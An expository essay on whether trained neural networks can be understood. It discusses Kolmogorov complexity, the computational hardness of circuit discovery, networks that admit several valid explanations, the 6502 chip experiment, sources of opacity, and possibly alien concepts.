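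Trying all the short programs doesn't solve this problem, because some of them run forever and no general test identifies which ones. We can run them all in parallel and record each one that prints x. This finds shorter and shorter descriptions of x, but it never guarantees that the latest is the shortest.

Researchers can therefore find a short description of a particular network and check that it works, but they can't easily show that there isn't one. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that every consistent system of axioms has a limit L such that the system can't be used to prove, for any particular string, that the shortest program that prints it is longer than L. Otherwise a short program could search the system's proofs for one of this kind and print the string, even though the string had been proved to need a longer program. L is roughly the length of the program that lists the proofs,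 which is a few kilobytes for the standard axioms of mathematics.

Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that understanding a trained network is impossible. Chaitin's theorem rules out one such proof, since nobody can prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that AlexNet's weights can't be described in, say, 100 kilobytes. The theorem doesn't rule out arguments based on probability or on limits to how long a program may run.

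Even if something has a low Kolmogorov complexity, people may not be able to find its short description. Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage using biographies drawn at random. If their computer used ordinary pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a short seed, then the program and seed are a short description of all 20 million biographies. Someone who had only the trained model would have little hope of recovering that description.

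### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a network contains a small circuit that explains some behaviour, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for plain networks of layered units. They define a circuit as a subset of the units with the connections between them. One of their queries is:

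*Given a network M, an input x and a number u, find a circuit C of at most u units such that C(x) = M(x), or report that there is none.*

To check a proposed circuit, one only has to switch off the other units and run the network once. But a network of 100 units has about 19 trillion possible circuits of up to ten units, and trying them all at a million checks per second would take over seven months. With 1,000 units, the same search would take about 8 billion years.

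Adolfi and colleagues proved that this query is NP-complete. It belongs to a large family of problems, including many in scheduling and routing, whose solutions are easy to check but that no known method solves fast in every case. "Fast" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

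The query becomes harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Even checking a single circuit is then difficult, because 100 binary inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a researcher's test data often fail on other data.

Finding a small circuit stays hard even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its weights and the circuit itself are all small. A search through every circuit of ten units takes time that grows as the tenth power of the number of units in the network, and under standard assumptions no method avoids this kind of growth. A fast method also can't guarantee a circuit that is at most a fixed number of units larger than the smallest one.

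Some related queries are easier.

| Query | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u units that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Find at most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Check that no removal of up to k units from a given set changes the output | Hard in general, feasible if the set is small | Hard in general, feasible if the set and the number of inputs are small |
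| Find units that respond to every example of one kind and none of another | Fast | Unknown |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output, and one unit it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |

The last query can be answered quickly, but the circuit it finds may still contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful. Suppose the units are removed one after another, in any order. The whole network gives the right output, and at some point the output becomes wrong. The units left just before that point form a circuit that works but fails if the next unit is removed. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the change can locate such a point among 1,000 units in about ten runs.

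Removing units one at a time, and keeping only those whose removal matters, can also miss smaller circuits. Suppose two units add 1 and −1 to the same total. Removing either one changes the total, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would leave it unchanged. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a widely used method of automated circuit discovery works in roughly this way. They think it succeeds when the goal is a circuit with some essential parts, but they don't expect it to find the smallest circuit.

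### Do trained networks inherit the difficulty?

These results concern the worst case. Researchers prove that a query is hard by constructing networks whose weights encode a problem already known to be hard, and training may never produce such networks. Engineers train networks with billions of weights even though training, too, is hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-complete to choose weights for a network of just three units so that it fits a given set of examples.

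Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find. But they say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

That evidence is ambiguous. A search can fail because the small circuit is well hidden, because there is no small circuit, or because the method divides the network into the wrong parts. Searches also sometimes succeed. Gao and colleagues found a small circuit for closing a quotation mark, although in a network they had trained to have few connections. Under a stricter test, the search for the components that produce "her" returned many more components, but nobody knows whether a smaller set would also have passed.

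A direct test would use trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Researchers could compare the smallest circuits with those that fast methods find, and check whether the gap widens as the networks grow. They could also translate the query for a single input into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, which is just as hard in the worst case but which existing programs can solve in many practical cases. For now, the proofs are only a weak reason to give up on any particular network, although they do give good reason not to expect a method that is guaranteed to work on all of them.

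In a brain, each test of a circuit requires an experiment. Adolfi and colleagues cite Venkatakrishnan Ramaswamy, who argued in 2019 that the most complete kinds of causal understanding can require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but one could silence about 10⁹¹ different sets of them. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), Adolfi and van Rooij argue that explaining cognition at this level of detail would stay computationally hard even if many other obstacles disappeared, and that approximation would not help.

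Adolfi and colleagues point out that both works treat the brain as an abstract graph, so their results do not carry over to artificial networks. The objection about worst cases also applies to those results, because a biologist who knows the cell types in a circuit can silence a whole type at a time and has far fewer combinations to consider.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one circuit may pass every test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* lists among the critiques of the field a 2025 paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who treat an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. They trained very small networks to compute logical functions so that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several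 interpretations. Several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

A network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. Its task is "exclusive or", which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. The units are

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, a + b), h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1),

and the output is ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄). Anything above ¼ counts as a yes.

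| a and b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ and ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |

With h₃ and h₄ removed, the network still answers all four ordinary cases correctly, by checking whether either input exceeds the other. With h₁ and h₂ removed instead, it also answers them correctly, by checking whether at least one input is on but not both. Two researchers who each found only one of these circuits could therefore report that the network uses different methods, with equally good evidence.

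In this example, describing the whole network resolves the conflict, because the network runs both methods side by side. The methods also give different results when both inputs are ½, so testing a wider range of inputs can distinguish the two circuits. A milder ambiguity remains, because h₃ can be described as counting the ones or as detecting whether there are any. Both descriptions are true of the ordinary inputs and differ only in how much detail they give.

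*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* accepts multiplicity of this milder kind. It rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition and draws a comparison with biology, where a neuron's firing is a single step in one mechanism and the product of a lower-level mechanism of ion channels. Which level to describe depends on the purpose. This is persuasive for accounts that fit inside one another, but it doesn't help to choose between accounts that contradict one another at the same level, which requires further experiments.

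Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the internal structure of a network that generalises contains an explanation of the network's behaviour. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer, not just its output. In a longer version of the paper, they argue that the network's own explanation is unique.

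Their standard would reject an algorithm that reaches the right answer by steps the network doesn't take. But the only description that matches every activation is the network itself, which nobody can read. To shorten it, a researcher has to ignore some differences between activations, and different choices about what to ignore can lead to different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this when they endorse the maxim known as Dmitry's Koan, that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. So even if the network's own explanation is unique, its readable summaries may not be.

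In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for what stays the same. They cite studies in which an algorithm remained fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. They also cite the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found beneath unstable SAE entries. A researcher can then claim to understand what recurs and treat the rest as one possible way to divide it up.

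A network can be understood even if it has several correct descriptions. The mechanic can think of a cooling system as a set of parts or as a flow of heat, and she will replace the thermostat either way. Having several explanations becomes a problem when two of them lead to different repairs and nobody has tested which repair works. It also matters when comparing the network with the brain. If a neuron behaves like h₁, the brain may use one of the network's two methods without the other, and we would miss the match if our explanation mentioned only h₃ and h₄.

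### A chip whose design is known

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, Lillicrap's co-author, tested whether failing to explain a system with every available method is a reason to suspect that it has no readable explanation. They used a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Engineers designed it, and a textbook can explain how its registers, arithmetic unit and clock work together.

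They simulated the chip as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. Then they applied the standard methods of neuroscience. They removed each transistor in turn, as in a lesion study. They also measured how each transistor's activity varied with the brightness of the screen, looked for correlations and rhythms, estimated which regions influenced which others, and reduced the whole chip's activity to a few dimensions.

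Removing a transistor had no effect on any of the three games in about 45% of cases and stopped all three in a similar share. Some transistors were essential to just one game. No part of the chip is specialized for *Donkey Kong*, so a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs might belong to a circuit for some basic operation that the other two games don't use. A neuroscientist might still mistake it for a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Other analyses found real structure, including signals related to the clock, but they did not reveal how the chip processes information.

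The experiment shows that standard methods can fail on a system that is intelligible in principle. If similar methods fail on a brain or a trained network, that is therefore poor evidence that the system has no readable description. The comparison is limited because many chips stop working when a single transistor fails, whereas brains and trained networks usually tolerate the loss of one unit. The three games also cover only a narrow range of behaviour. An engineer who could write programs for the chip would learn far more by testing one instruction at a time.

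Experiments designed to distinguish between specific hypotheses can reveal more than a general survey. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in both halves of the brain stayed active throughout the delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Together, these results indicated that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If researchers had only removed one part and found that the animal still performed the task, the result would have suggested that the part was unimportant.

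### What makes a network opaque?

Readers may not be able to understand a description of a network even after someone has found it. Anders Søgaard, a philosopher and computer scientist who co-wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot explain how its weights came from its training data.

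Søgaard considers five properties that people blame for opacity and tests each by adding it to a model that everybody finds clear. A rule that accepts red cylinders and blue boxes, but rejects blue cylinders and red boxes, is nonlinear and still easy to follow, so nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque. He concludes the same about continuous values and about internal variables that stand for nothing in particular. But no reader could follow a set of a million nested rules, so he concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

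He attributes training-opacity to learning in small steps whose result depends on the order of the examples. Even a network with two weights can have it, because thousands of examples may have adjusted each weight. Lillicrap and Kording regard training as the part that people can understand, but they mean the learning rule. Someone can fully understand that rule without knowing which photographs led a network to confuse huskies with wolves.

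Søgaard also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. ARC's network of 432 parameters is a likely counterexample. People understand the adding network better even though it is much larger, so he could not easily defend the hypothesis by replying that 432 parameters is not small. The length of the description explains these cases better than the number of weights does. It also explains why his million rules are unreadable, provided they have no pattern.

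Consistent with this view, his proposed remedy is to approximate a network with a smaller model, minimising a weighted sum of the model's size and its disagreement with the original. This objective is close to the two-part code. He compares the task to summarising a novel, where a shorter summary has to leave more out.

Søgaard's definition also depends on what an expert can see on inspection. Nobody could have identified the adding network's algorithm by looking at its weights before researchers analysed them. A network can therefore be opaque to an expert today and still be intelligible in principle.

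### Could some concepts be beyond people?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a more serious obstacle, which is that a network may rely on concepts that people lack. Effort or a good explanation could make some of these accessible, but others, which they call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms. If a network's behaviour depends mostly on alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed.

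Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may use notes, computers and well-designed explanations, and may take as long as they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field depends on at least the weak form, but they offer no argument that it is true. They also leave the class of complexity undefined, so nobody can yet test the conjecture precisely.

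The inspiration comes from the physicist David Deutsch and from the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. Someone simulating a model with 8 billion weights using pencil and paper, at one multiplication per second, would take about 250 years to produce a single token and still not know why the model produced it. An argument for the principle would therefore have to show that the steps can be summarized.

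The principle is compatible with much of what Lillicrap and Kording say, because it concerns the algorithms by which networks generalise, not the facts they store. A store of separate facts, like a telephone directory, can be incompressible without containing any alien concepts. The two positions conflict only if the algorithms themselves, such as those that distinguish huskies from wolves, turn out to consist of very many exceptions.

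There is some evidence that people can learn concepts from networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Lisa Schut and colleagues, who in 2023 extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess. They chose concepts that seemed absent from human games and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then found AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. The sample was small, and a player may learn to choose the right move without being able to explain the concept. Still, these players were able to learn concepts that nobody had taught before, after decades of chess had prepared them to do so.

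What people can understand also depends on their tools. Long multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals and routine in decimal notation. The networks that multiply on a clock seemed hopelessly complicated until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent. Anyone who claims that a network is beyond human understanding therefore needs to specify which people they mean, with what training and what notation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the reader's existing concepts and goals.

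### Would an explanation for machines count?

Suppose an AI system produced an accurate description of a vision network that was a thousandth of the network's length. Other AI systems could use it to predict every mistake the network makes, but no person could follow it. This would show that a short description exists and that an AI system can find it. The network would still not be intelligible in the sense used here, which requires that a person can follow the description.

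It could still be useful. An engineer could ask the AI system which photographs the network will get wrong, test the answers, and ask for a repair. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish believing a prediction because its source has a good record from believing it because one understands the reasons. The engineer would have only the system's record to rely on, and it might not hold for a kind of photograph that nobody had tested.

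Mathematicians faced a similar case in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof required checking well over a thousand configurations. Mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that they could not see from the proof why it was true. But anyone could check any single configuration and understand the argument that reduced all maps to this list.

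An explanation written by an AI system might have the same form, with an outline that a person can follow and so many details that a person can only sample them. The philosopher John Zerilli distinguishes models that someone can take in all at once from those that one can only inspect piece by piece. A person could inspect such an explanation piece by piece without ever holding the whole of it in mind, as a mechanic does with a thousand-page manual. This would be better than trusting answers that no one can inspect, provided that the pieces are faithful and that their effects don't depend on thousands of other pieces. If the effects do depend on one another, a person could verify every piece and still not know what the network will do.
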